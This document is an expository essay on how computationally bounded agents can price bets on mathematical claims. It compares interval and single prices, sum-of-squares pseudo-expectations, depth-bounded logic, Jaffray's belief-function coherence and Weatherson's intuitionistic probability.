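Partway through its search, a proof-searching agent will pay 1 for a bet on a theorem it has proved, which is sure to return 1, and nothing for any other bet. No combination of these purchases can lose money, so its prices avoid sure loss. They are still incoherent, because its buying price for a bet on a theorem it has not yet proved is 0 and its selling price is 1, when both should be 1. The agent therefore misses some certain gains.

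An agent with single prices has no safe position like this, because it must buy and sell at the same price. The sentence σ shows that every computable set of single prices is wrong about some sentence, and any error about a theorem leads to a sure loss, either from buying or from selling. A computable agent can therefore avoid sure loss with intervals but not with single prices.

How much this matters depends on whether a norm that nobody can satisfy still binds anyone. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that a norm does not bind real agents if no computable agent can satisfy it. If the cases are completions, this principle implies that neither de Finetti's condition nor Walley's coherence binds anyone who reasons about arithmetic. The requirement to avoid sure loss may still bind an agent with intervals. The philosopher Jennifer Carr, whose view Lopez-Wild discusses,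 defends theories of ideal rationality in which "ought" does not imply "can", so she could keep coherence as an ideal that everybody falls short of. Lopez-Wild replies that under such a theory there is no interesting difference between a careful planner and someone who makes decisions by horoscope, because both are irrational.

### Why the safe agent cannot learn from examples

The proof-searching agent avoids sure loss because it pays nothing for a bet on any unproved sentence. If it paid even 0.01 for such a bet and Peano arithmetic refuted the sentence, it would be sure to lose money. It can therefore safely offer a positive price only if it knows that the sentence is not refutable. When a finite calculation can settle the sentence, as with a claim about a digit of pi, this amounts to knowing that the sentence is true.

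Suppose a program takes a number and prints either 0 or 1, always within a known time. It has printed 1 for each of the first million numbers, and the agent has not yet run it on the next. Most people would pay a good deal for a bet that it will print 1 again. But Peano arithmetic either proves or refutes that it will, and if it refutes this, any positive price for the bet is a sure loss. A million successes therefore do not justify raising the agent's price above 0, and more successes would not either. Similarly, the prime number theorem suggests a price of 1/230 for a bet that a given number near 10^100 is prime, but that price is a sure loss if the number is composite.

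The sentence σ shows how cautious the agent has to be. If we lower the threshold of 1/2 in the construction of σ and ask the program for more precision, we can make the agent's buying price for σ as small as we like. So for every computable agent that avoids sure loss, there is some theorem the agent will not buy for more than 0.01 or sell for less than 1. Anyone can prove this theorem by running the agent's pricing program on it and writing down the steps.

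Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe an algorithm that learns to predict patterns among mathematical statements, often long before it has the resources to evaluate the statements. It can do this because their criterion assesses trades against what the agent has proved so far, not against the completions of arithmetic.

### Propositional logic is already hard

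The difficulty remains even when no infinite search for proofs is needed. For formulas that join k basic sentences with "and", "or" and "not", a program can answer every question about sure loss by checking all 2^k ways of making the basic sentences true or false. But checking them all takes too long when k is large, and there may be no fast method.

Deciding whether a list of buying prices for such formulas avoids sure loss is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" can be checked quickly using a short certificate, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody knows a method for solving them whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

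For n prices, the certificate is a probability distribution under which each formula's probability is at least its price. The certificate can be short even though there are 2^k cases, because a standard result about linear programs guarantees that if any distribution satisfies the n prices, so does one that gives positive probability to at most n + 1 cases. The problem is also as hard as any in NP, because it includes satisfiability, the original NP-complete problem, as a special case. A price of 1 on a single formula avoids sure loss exactly when some assignment of truth values makes the formula true.

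The same formula shows that the test is just as hard for single prices. Separate buying and selling prices help only because an agent can set a buying price without running the test. A buying price of 0 avoids sure loss for any formula. That price is coherent only if the formula is false in at least one case, so to price coherently the agent would have to recognise tautologies (formulas true in every case). In arithmetic, no program can do what coherence requires, while in propositional logic a program can, but perhaps not in any reasonable time.

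### Admitting impossible cases

Most philosophers who have answered Savage kept single prices and changed the possibility space. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that the space should contain the cases that are possible as far as the agent can tell. Pettigrew (2020) develops this idea in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, where a case is personally possible for an agent if the agent has not ruled it out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity. Pettigrew uses these cases because he holds that an option is irrational only if the agent can see a better one from its own limited point of view. On this view, a gambler who profits from the agent by knowing the sixth decimal of pi has shown only that the agent lacks information.

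Pettigrew illustrates how the range of permitted prices narrows as an agent learns logic. Suppose an agent has opinions about three sentences, A, B and C, but has not noticed that C is "A or B". It then has eight personally possible cases, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false. Any prices between 0 and 1 avoid sure loss over these eight cases. When the agent notices the form of C, it rules out the four cases that conflict with it. If it later finds that A and B are incompatible, it rules out one more. With prices of 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, the permitted single prices for C change as follows.

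| What the agent has noticed | Cases left | Permitted price for C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 to 1 |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| A and B are also incompatible | 3 | 0.7 |

The price of 0.8 for C that led to a sure loss in de Finetti's game is acceptable at first, but it becomes a mistake when the agent understands what C means. De Finetti's rule of addition applies in full once the agent has worked out the logic it depends on.

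Daniel Garber came to the problem from the history of science. Einstein became more confident in his theory of gravity because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the oddity for more than half a century, so the observation could not raise any probabilities. Einstein learned that his equations implied it, which an agent certain of every logical truth could never learn. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber calls it absurd to treat logical and empirical ignorance differently, as is usual. He thinks it no more irrational not to know the first prime above a million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

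Garber's solution is to treat "H implies E" as a basic sentence in its own right, with a truth value that the agent's logic does not fix. The agent knows only how "and", "or" and "not" work, plus the rule that if H is true and H implies E, then E is true. Suppose that it is already certain of E, and that it divides its remaining belief like this:

| | H implies E | H does not imply E |
|---|---|---|
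| H true | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| H false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The probability of H is 0.4. When the agent discovers that H implies E, only the first column remains, and the probability of H rises to 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. This is ordinary conditioning on a fact of logic, but it may not explain Einstein's case. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach of this type can solve the problem of old evidence, and that a standard Bayesian solution exists.

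In 2004 Gaifman proposed restricting the rules of deduction, so that an agent need not automatically give equivalent sentences the same probability. By 1974 de Finetti had already relaxed the requirements on which gambles an agent must price. His agent has to price sums and multiples of the gambles it has already priced, but not every logical combination, so it can have prices for A and for B but none for "A and B".

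Seidenfeld and colleagues object that all of these proposals except Hacking's are still too demanding, because people's actual reasoning need not follow even the weakened rules. The complexity of propositional logic supports this objection, since Garber's agent must be certain of every tautology, however long, and recognising tautologies is no easier than solving the satisfiability problem. Seidenfeld and colleagues also object that none of the proposals includes a theory of how an agent should use its modified probabilities to make decisions.

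They ask Hacking what remains of the distinction between coherent and incoherent beliefs if each agent determines its own cases. Pettigrew answers that every agent has to respect what it has worked out for itself, though no sentence binds everyone. He has often proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so it would be irrational for him to doubt it. This preserves the distinction for people who reason a lot, but an agent that never thinks about its sentences still counts as coherent whatever it believes. Pettigrew therefore needs a separate account of when ignorance is blameworthy, which he bases on a theorem by I. J. Good about the value of acquiring information.

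### The Statistician's Stooge

Good also invented an assistant, the Statistician's Stooge, who sees all the data and passes on only what the statistician has asked for. Seidenfeld and colleagues use the Stooge to change the quantity the agent has beliefs about, without changing the possibility space. The statistician in the earlier example knows pi to five decimals and wants the probability, 2/π, that a random point in a circle lands in the inscribed square. The Stooge picks a circle whose square has its corners at (±1, ±1), so he can check whether a point lies in the square without knowing pi. He draws 10^16 points and reports how many landed in "a region S", without mentioning that S is the square.

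The statistician now treats θ, the proportion of the circle that S covers, as an ordinary unknown quantity. She can begin by considering all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, and her beliefs are precisely coherent. In the example, the observed frequency is 0.63661977236, and her probability that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990 is above 0.999. The Stooge knows that θ is 2/π, and any value in that range makes the sixth decimal of pi 2, so he can tell her that she is more than 99.9 per cent sure of the digit.

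She reaches this result only because the Stooge withholds something she could have used. Statisticians normally accept a principle of total evidence, which requires them to use everything they know, and the Stooge violates it for her. Seidenfeld and colleagues also point out that, to instruct the Stooge, the statistician must work out exactly what she knows about pi and find a substitute quantity that preserves that knowledge. There is no recipe for doing this. They propose instead to let the agent be incoherent and measure how incoherent she is.

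### Single prices over a weaker space

None of these replies gives a reason to prefer intervals to single prices. If an agent's possibility space has one case for each value of the sixth decimal, it can price a bet on each digit at 0.1 and avoid sure loss. It can also avoid sure loss by buying each bet at 0 and selling it at 1. More generally, Walley's theorem shows that whenever buying prices avoid sure loss over some space, some distribution over that space has expectations at least as high as those prices. These expectations are single prices that pass de Finetti's test.

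No program can compute a probability distribution over the completions of arithmetic, so a bounded agent cannot use one. A program can compute a distribution over weaker cases that need only respect "and", "or" and "not". It treats every sentence that is not built from others with these words as the toss of a separate fair coin, and finds the probability of any combination by going through the possible tosses. The resulting probabilities are additive and computable, though the agent starts out giving 0.5 to "the sixth decimal is 7".

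Suppose an agent treats the ten sentences about the sixth decimal as independent fair coins, then proves that exactly one of them is true. Of the 2¹⁰ possible outcomes, ten remain, all equally likely, so each digit gets a probability of 0.1. Since the agent can reach this probability by ordinary conditioning, it needs some other reason to use an interval instead.

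## Do limits on reasoning make beliefs non-additive?

Limited reasoning might itself be a reason to use intervals. In Walley's theory, a lack of computing power can leave an agent's prices unfinished, but it does not change what coherence requires. Two groups of researchers have since changed the requirement so that an agent is rational if it respects every consequence it can reach by a specified kind of limited reasoning. Both groups' theories include agents with non-additive beliefs, but the limit on reasoning does not cause the non-additivity.

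### Certifying that a gamble is safe

Under the ordinary axioms, an agent must accept every gamble that never loses and refuse every gamble that is sure to lose. Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, point out that recognising such gambles can be hard. Suppose a gamble's payoff depends on two real numbers, x₁ and x₂, as follows:

4x₁⁴ + 4x₁³x₂ − 3x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴.

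It is hard to see at a glance whether this can ever be negative. It cannot, because it equals

(2x₁² − 2x₂² + x₁x₂)² + (x₂² + 2x₁x₂)²,

and the square of a real number is never negative. For polynomials in general, deciding whether a negative value occurs is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Deciding whether a polynomial is a sum of squares is much easier. A program can do it with semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming, in a time that grows polynomially with the number of variables once the highest permitted degree is fixed. The easier test misses some safe gambles. For example, x₁²x₂²(x₁² + x₂² − 1) + 1 is never negative, but it is not a sum of squares.

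Benavoli and colleagues therefore ask less of the agent. Let K be the set of sums of squares up to some fixed degree. Their theory keeps the rules for scaling and adding accepted gambles, along with a technical rule about limits, and replaces the other two axioms:

- K1: if X is in K, the agent accepts X.
- K2: if −X − ε is in K for some ε > 0, the agent does not accept X.

K2 says that the agent must refuse a gamble if it can certify that the gamble always loses at least ε. The natural extension changes in the same way. The agent's buying price for X is now the highest μ for which some multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 put

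X − μ − Σ λᵢ[Xᵢ − L(Xᵢ)]

in K. In Walley's version, this expression only has to be non-negative in every case. The new condition is stricter, so the bounded price is never higher than Walley's, provided that the agent's original prices avoid sure loss. If the possibility space is suitably bounded, the price rises towards Walley's as the permitted degree increases.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019), in *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics (Extended version)*, generalise from sums of squares to any suitable set K of never-negative gambles whose members a program can recognise in polynomial time. They call an agent P-coherent if it accepts nothing that it can certify as a sure loss. They present the theory as a logic with the usual rules of inference but fewer tautologies, meaning gambles that everyone must accept. They argue that quantum theory is such a theory,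 and that its paradoxes arise when we judge it by the standards of an unbounded reasoner.

### Three questions with two possible answers

Let x, y and z stand for the answers to three yes-or-no questions in mathematics, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. Consider the gamble S = xy + yz + xz. Since x², y² and z² are all 1,

(x + y + z)² = 3 + 2S.

The left side is a square, so S is at least −1.5. An agent that may square only first-degree expressions cannot certify a tighter bound. But the actual minimum is −1, because S is 3 when all three answers agree and −1 when one differs from the other two.

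Whether this mistake costs the agent money depends on whether it buys or sells S. If the agent buys S at −1.5, somebody pays it 1.5 to take a gamble that loses at most 1, so it gains at least 0.5. An agent that uses −1.5 only as a buying price is therefore safe, though it will turn down S at −1.2, which would have gained it at least 0.2.

An agent that treats −1.5 as its single price for S will also sell S at −1.5, which means it pays 1.5 to be rid of S and loses at least 0.5 in every case. K2 does not prevent this sale, because to refuse it the agent would have to certify that S + 1.5 is always at least some positive ε, and it has certified only that S + 1.5 is at least 0.

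The mistake is easier to see in bets on sentences. A bet on "x and y are equal" pays (1 + xy)/2, so a price of −0.5 for xy means a price of 0.25 for this bet. If the agent sets the same price for the other two pairs, it thinks any two of the questions probably have different answers. That is reasonable for one pair, or even two, but not for all three, because with three questions and only two possible answers, at least one pair must match. A bettor who buys all three bets for 0.75 therefore collects at least 1, a gain of at least 0.25. Doubling the stakes gives the earlier gain of 0.5.

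An agent that may also square second-degree expressions can find the mistake. Multiplying out (S + 1)² and replacing x², y² and z² by 1 gives 4(S + 1). Therefore S + 1 = (S + 1)²/4, which certifies that S is at least −1. This certificate has degree 4 because it squares S + 1, which has degree 2.

### Additive prices that are not probabilities

In the bounded theory, linear functionals take the place of the probability distributions in Walley's credal sets. A linear functional F gives a number to every gamble up to the permitted degree, subject to these conditions:

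- F(1) = 1.
- F(X + Y) = F(X) + F(Y), and F(cX) = cF(X) for every number c.
- F(h²) ≥ 0 for every expression h whose square has at most the permitted degree.

The agent's buying price for X is the lowest F(X) among the functionals that give every gamble the agent accepts a value of at least 0. The 2017 conference version of the paper stated this duality incorrectly, so the revised version changed the definition of bounded rationality. By the second condition, each functional is additive, like an ordinary expectation.

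For the three questions, let F(x) = F(y) = F(z) = 0 and F(xy) = F(yz) = F(xz) = −0.5. To check the third condition, take h = a + bx + cy + dz. Then

F(h²) = a² + ½[(b − c)² + (c − d)² + (b − d)²],

which is never negative. So F is a permitted functional, and it values S at −1.5. This also proves that no certificate of degree 2 can give a bound better than −1.5.

The prices in F do not come from any probability distribution. A bet on "all three answers agree" pays (1 + S)/4, so F values it at −1/8. We can reproduce F with weights that sum to 1 by giving −1/16 to each of the two cases in which the answers agree and 3/16 to each of the other six. In the ordinary theory, a negative probability is a sign of incoherence, but Benavoli and colleagues treat it as a consequence of bounded rationality. They proved in 2019 that a P-coherent agent accepts a sure loss it cannot certify if and only if the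 gambles it accepts fit only distributions with some negative weights.

The errors can be much larger than 0.5. The 2017 paper gives a functional that assigns −31 to the gamble 1 + x₁⁴x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ − x₁²x₂², whose payoff is never below 26/27. An agent that set its prices with this functional would pay somebody 31 to take the gamble.

Computer scientists call such functionals pseudo-expectations, and the imaginary distribution behind one a pseudo-distribution. Barak and Steurer (2014), in *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms*, survey their use in designing algorithms for hard problems. They prefer this notation to Jean Bernard Lasserre's "moment matrices", which Benavoli and colleagues use, so the two literatures describe the same objects. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) introduces sum-of-squares proofs as the duals of pseudo-distributions.

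*Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) explains pseudo-expectations with a character called the Charlatan, who claims to know a joint distribution of x, y and z in which each is +1 or −1 and their sum is always 0. No such distribution exists, since three odd numbers cannot sum to 0. When asked for the expectation of any polynomial up to degree 2, the Charlatan answers with the values of F above. These answers are consistent with one another, and the listener must ask about a polynomial of degree 4 to expose the lie.

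Pseudo-expectations can also represent uncertainty about a fact that the agent's information already settles. Suppose someone takes a random network and hides a clique in it by joining a large group of its points all to one another. The network determines which points belong to the clique, but finding them may take too long, so a bounded observer is like someone who does not know a digit of pi. *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (2016) proposes to measure the observer's ignorance by pseudo-expectations, which are additive and which it describes as computational analogues of Bayesian probabilities.

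So an agent in this theory can have limited powers of reasoning and additive beliefs. It can also have non-additive beliefs, but for the same reason as in Walley's theory. Suppose an agent has accepted no bets about x, y and z except those it can certify. Its buying price is 0 for each of the bets "x and y are equal", "y and z are equal" and "x and z are equal", and 0.75 for the three together. An equally ignorant agent with unlimited powers of reasoning would also pay 0 for each bet, but 1 for the three together. Both agents have non-additive prices because they have no opinion about the answers, and limited reasoning only lowers the price of the three together from 1 to 0.75.

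If the limited agent wanted single prices, it could treat x, y and z as fair coins and price S at 0. No bettor could then guarantee a profit in all eight cases. Finding such prices is harder when the agent already has many opinions, because it may be unable to tell whether any probability distribution fits them all.

### Reasoning by cases

The other theory limits logical deduction. Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-Based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, introduce it with a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80 per cent of people get this wrong, and most of them say that it is impossible to tell. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she is not, Jack, who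 is married, is looking at her.

Marcello D'Agostino, Marcelo Finger and Dov Gabbay developed a logic in which the depth of an inference is the number of nested suppositions of this kind it needs. At depth 0, an agent only unpacks and combines the information it already has. From "A and B" it infers A, and from "A or B" together with "not A" it infers B. It never supposes anything, so without information it cannot infer even "A or not A". At depth 1, it may pick a sentence that occurs in its premises or in the conclusion, suppose first that the sentence is true and then that it is false, and accept whatever follows at depth 0 in both cases. For any fixed depth, a program can check inferences in polynomial time, and every valid inference of propositional logic can be made at some depth.

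Baldi and Hosni build degrees of belief on this logic. The agent starts with a list of sentences about which it has information, and divides a total mass of 1 among them. To go one level deeper, it splits a sentence α into "α and β" and "α and not β", and divides the mass of α between the two. After k rounds of splitting:

- B_k(φ) is the total mass of the consistent sentences from which φ follows at depth 0.
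- Pl_k(φ), the plausibility of φ, is the total mass of the sentences from which "not φ" does not follow at depth 0.

We can read B_k as a buying price and Pl_k as a selling price, as with ordinary belief functions.

Their main example is an urn made famous by Daniel Ellsberg. One third of the balls are red, and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions. At depth 0, the agent's beliefs are non-additive: it gives 1/3 to "red" and 2/3 to "yellow or green", but 0 to "yellow" and 0 to "green". At depth 1, it takes the case where the ball is yellow or green, supposes first that the ball is yellow and then that it is not, and divides the mass of 2/3 between the two suppositions. If it divides the mass equally, each colour gets 1/3 and the beliefs are additive.

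However, the agent's original doubt about yellow did not come from a lack of reasoning, since someone who had worked out every logical consequence of the information would still not know how many of the balls were yellow. The equal division is a judgement based on symmetry, and Baldi and Hosni note that the agent could have divided the mass differently.

This example has a purely logical conclusion, which helps to separate the judgement from the deduction. Suppose an agent has proved that exactly one of A and B is true, that A implies C, and that B implies C, but has not yet put these results together. It gives a mass of 1 to the conjunction of all three. At depth 1 it supposes A and then "not A", and assigns 0.6 of the mass to A and 0.4 to "not A".

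| Sentence | B₀ | Pl₀ | B₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

C follows directly from A. From "not A", the agent infers B and then C. So B₁(C) is 1 however the agent divides the mass, and B₀(C) was 0 only because the agent had not done this reasoning. The values 0.6 and 0.4 do not follow from anything the agent has proved. The agent could reason from both suppositions, become certain of C, and still refuse to say how likely A is. Its buying prices would then be 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for "A or B". These prices are non-additive but coherent in Walley's sense, and an agent with unlimited time could hold them too.

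In Baldi and Hosni's 2020 theory, deeper reasoning lets the agent draw more conclusions without making it divide the masses, and its beliefs may remain non-additive even when the depth has no limit. Their 2022 theory keeps the same family of logics but requires the agent to divide mass at every split, so this requirement makes beliefs additive in the limit.

### Convergence and its price

Baldi and Hosni prove that every probability function on the sentences of propositional logic is the limit of the values B_k for some sequence of splits and masses. They also prove that the limit of B_k is a probability function if the agent never gives mass to a hidden contradiction and if, for each φ in the language, it keeps splitting until every sentence it holds settles φ at depth 0. With n basic sentences, the sequence in their proof reaches the exact probabilities at depth n. By then the agent has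 split its information into all 2ⁿ ways of making the basic sentences true or false, which is the calculation that a bounded agent wanted to avoid.

Fixing the depth makes the calculations easier. Deciding whether any probability function satisfies a list of linear constraints, such as "A is at least twice as probable as B", is NP-complete. Baldi and Hosni show that the corresponding question about B_k and Pl_k takes only polynomial time for each fixed k. Their result assumes that the agent's starting list consists of the sentences in the constraints, that the agent makes the same suppositions for every sentence on the list, and that it supposes only sentences that occur as parts of those on the list. The constraints are also weaker, because they use B_k for the quantity that should be smaller and Pl_k for the quantity that should be larger.

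A polynomial-time procedure can still be slow. If the sentences have m parts in all, the procedure at depth k may have to try m raised to the power 2^k − 1 ways of splitting them. With 50 parts, that is 50 ways at depth 1, 125,000 at depth 2 and about 780 billion at depth 3. Baldi and Hosni describe the search as essentially brute force and hope to find better algorithms.

The ban on hidden contradictions is a more serious difficulty. The sentences "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q" cannot all be true, but an agent using only the depth-0 rules cannot derive a contradiction from them. An agent that gave their conjunction a mass of 0.2 would pay up to 0.2 for a bet that can never win. Baldi and Hosni assume that the agent's sentences contain no such contradictions, but their polynomial-time procedure removes only those visible at depth 0. Finding the rest is as hard as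 the satisfiability problem. If there are no hidden contradictions, the prices B_k avoid sure loss. The depth-0 rules are valid, so B_k(φ) is never more than the mass of the sentences that really imply φ, and this mass is an ordinary belief function.

### Long calculations

The number of suppositions is also a poor measure of how hard a mathematical question is. A computer can compute the sixth decimal of pi with a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates. The output of each gate follows from its inputs at depth 0, so the digit follows from a description of the circuit without any suppositions. An agent whose information includes this description must therefore give the correct digit a belief of 1 at depth 0, even if the circuit has a billion gates. But an agent with no information gives "A or not A" a belief of 0 at depth 0, although most people accept that sentence at once.

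Low-degree sum-of-squares certificates can also follow a circuit step by step. Both theories give an agent enough time for any straightforward calculation whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. So under either theory, the person in Savage's example can remain uncertain about a remote digit of pi only if we assume that person doesn't know how to calculate it.

### Who can exploit such an agent?

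An agent that uses a pseudo-expectation for its single prices can lose money to someone with very modest abilities. In the example of the three questions, the bettor only has to notice that two of the answers must match. The same mistake occurs with any odd number of questions. For 101 questions, let S be the sum of the products of all pairs of answers. The bettor only has to know that an odd number of odd numbers has an odd sum. The square of the sum of the answers is therefore at least 1, so S is at least −50. According to a result explained in *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness*, an agent restricted to certificates of degree 100 can still value S at −50.5. It needs degree 102 to discover the mistake, and a general search for certificates of that degree would take longer than going through all 2¹⁰¹ cases.

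Sums of squares are known to work poorly on questions about odd and even numbers. The example may not be typical, because researchers conjecture that no efficient method does better than sums of squares on many problems with noisy data. Still, it shows that accepting every gain one can certify by a particular method is different from accepting every gain one could find in the time available.

Two bounded agents with different methods can exploit each other. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019), in *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence*, study an agent whose gambles depend on unknown probabilities θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The agent certifies that a gamble is non-negative by writing it as a sum of products of these probabilities with non-negative coefficients, which a linear program can find. The gamble θ₁² − θ₁θ₂ + θ₂² is never negative, but at degree 2 the agent's buying price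 for it is −0.5. At higher degrees the price approaches 0 without reaching it. An agent that uses sums of squares can certify the gamble in one line, since it equals (θ₁ − θ₂/2)² + ¾θ₂². If the first agent adopted a pseudo-expectation that valued the gamble at −0.5, the second could take the gamble from it and be paid 0.5 for doing so.

Using separate buying and selling prices protects the agent in these examples. If its original prices avoid sure loss, so do the prices it derives from its certificates, and no bettor can guarantee a profit at its expense, however much the bettor knows. Separate prices do not protect the agent from mistakes in the original prices. An agent that has already agreed to sell each of the three bets on matching answers at 0.25 is open to a sure loss, even if it leaves gaps between its other prices.

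K1 and K2 are plausible as norms because an agent can follow them. It would be odd for an agent to accept a gamble it has just proved to be a sure loss. But an agent can follow both norms with additive or non-additive prices, so they do not require it to leave a gap. The reason to leave one is that other bettors may know a better method. A gap also makes the agent miss profitable trades, as when it refused S at −1.2, so an agent that rarely meets better-informed bettors may reasonably prefer single prices.

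## What if a bet on a conjecture pays only when a proof appears?

De Finetti and Walley both assume that every bet pays what it owes, even when nobody could find out what that is. But a real bet on a conjecture pays only when a proof appears, and a real bet against it pays only when a refutation appears. If neither ever appears, both bettors lose their money. An agent might therefore reasonably pay less than 1 for the two bets together, which looks like a reason for non-additive beliefs.

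P versus NP is a suitable test case. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and the question is whether it contains all of NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed group is easy to check, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, and the post advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

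### Five contracts on one conjecture

Let φ be the sentence "P is not equal to NP". Suppose an agent gives probability 0.5 to "somebody will prove φ", 0.2 to "somebody will refute φ" and 0.3 to "nobody will ever settle φ". It can then price any contract that depends on these outcomes.

| The contract pays 1 | Proved (0.5) | Refuted (0.2) | Never settled (0.3) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if somebody proves φ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
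| if somebody refutes φ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| unless somebody refutes φ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| if somebody proves or refutes φ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| whatever happens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent will pay 0.5 for a bet on φ and 0.2 for a bet on "not φ". These prices sum to 0.7, although "φ or not φ" is a tautology.

In Walley's theory, the selling price of φ is 1 minus the buying price of "not φ", so here it is 0.8. As the table shows, a bet on φ is worth 0.5 if the buyer has to produce a proof to collect, and 0.8 if the seller has to produce a refutation to avoid paying. An agent that doesn't know which rule will apply can therefore buy at up to 0.5, and should sell only at 0.8 or more. The gap of 0.3 equals the agent's probability that nobody will settle φ.

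### Jaffray's theorem

In 1989 Jean-Yves Jaffray worked out which betting prices are coherent when the players may not learn the whole truth. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2015), in *Coherence in the aggregate*, compare his game with de Finetti's. In both games, the bookie names one price for each bet and the gambler chooses positive or negative stakes. But in Jaffray's, the players end up learning only some information, e, which may leave many sentences undecided. A bet on A pays 1 if e logically implies A, and 0 otherwise. The bookie's prices are coherent in Jaffray's sense if the gambler cannot choose stakes that make the bookie lose for every possible e.

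Suppose a gambler buys the bets on φ and "not φ" from the agent for 0.7 in total. In de Finetti's game the agent must pay out 1, so it is sure to lose 0.3. In Jaffray's game it loses 0.3 if somebody settles φ, but keeps the 0.7 if nobody does. The agent gives these outcomes probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so it expects to gain 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and the trade is fair by its own probabilities.

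Jaffray proved that prices for events in a finite space are coherent in this sense exactly when some belief function agrees with them. We can see why by treating each possible piece of news as a case. Every bet has a definite payoff in each case, so de Finetti's theorem applies, and the prices must be expectations under one probability distribution over the news. The price of A is then the total probability of the news that implies A, so the prices form a belief function whose masses are the probabilities of the news. Any news implies "φ or not φ", so a bet on that sentence costs 1.

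Jaffray's condition differs from Walley's. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, takes an example from N. Dalkey in which exactly one of three sentences is true and the agent knows only that none has a probability above ½. The agent's buying prices are 0 for a bet on any one sentence and ½ for a bet on the "or" of any two. Walley's theory allows these prices, but no belief function has these values. If the agent had to both buy and sell at these prices, a gambler could sell it the three bets on pairs for 1.5 and buy the three bets on single sentences from it for 0. If the news identified the true sentence, the agent would collect 2 and pay out 1, for a net loss of 0.5. It would lose at least as much if the news were less informative.

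Corsi, Flaminio and Hosni (2023), in *A logico-geometric comparison of coherence for non-additive uncertainty measures*, trace the difference to the rules of the betting games. Walley drops de Finetti's requirement that the agent be willing to buy or sell at the same price. Jaffray keeps this requirement but drops de Finetti's assumption that the truth is always revealed. Jaffray's agent therefore has non-additive prices even though its buying and selling prices for each contract are equal.

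### The probability of a proof

Pearl interprets belief functions in a way that seems well suited to mathematics. An agent has several logical theories and gives them probabilities that sum to 1. Its belief in A is the total probability of the theories from which A follows. Pearl calls this the probability of provability.

The continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, fits this description well. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, but some proposed further axioms prove it and others refute it. An agent unsure which axioms to adopt could give 0.5 to a theory that proves the hypothesis, 0.2 to one that refutes it and 0.3 to the standard axioms alone.

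The interpretation is less helpful to an agent that has already chosen its axioms. Pearl notes that "provability" here means logical consequence, whether or not anyone has written out a proof. With only one theory, every theorem gets a belief of 1 and every other sentence gets 0, so the agent is logically omniscient again. A bounded agent's 0.5 for "somebody will prove φ" instead depends partly on how hard it expects people to try, which is an empirical question, and partly on how likely it thinks a proof is to exist, which is a mathematical one. If the axioms are consistent and refute φ, nobody can prove φ from them, however likely the agent thought a proof was. The belief function therefore depends on probabilities about mathematics that the agent must already have.

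### Keeping additivity and changing the logic

*From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (Weatherson 2003) starts from the same observation about bets but keeps additivity. Weatherson asks the reader to price bets on whether O. J. Simpson murdered his wife. The winner receives $1 plus market interest from the day of the bet, so waiting costs nothing. Even so, it may be reasonable to offer less than 50 cents for each side, because we may never find out whether he did it.

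Weatherson's rule is that a bet wins when its sentence becomes known, and that a bet on "A or B" wins only when a bet on A or a bet on B wins. "φ or not φ" then pays nothing if nobody settles φ, so it is worth 0.7. This is the sum of the prices of φ and "not φ", so additivity holds. What fails is the law of excluded middle, which makes "φ or not φ" certain. Intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians adopt because they identify truth with proof, does without that law. Weatherson's probabilities obey four conditions:

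- A sentence that implies everything has probability 0.
- A logical truth has probability 1.
- If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A.
- Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B).

These conditions give ordinary probabilities under classical logic, and under intuitionistic logic they permit the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7. Weatherson proves a betting theorem for an agent that values a list of bets by adding up its beliefs in the propositions bet on. The agent's beliefs meet the four conditions for intuitionistic logic if and only if it never values one list above another that is guaranteed to pay at least as much.

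His "not φ" differs slightly from the contract in the table. In his picture, knowledge grows in stages, and "not φ" counts as known once no later stage could establish φ. If people learned that no proof of φ could appear, a bet on "not φ" would win under his rule, even though nobody had refuted φ. The 0.3 must therefore belong to a stage at which both a proof and a refutation are still possible.

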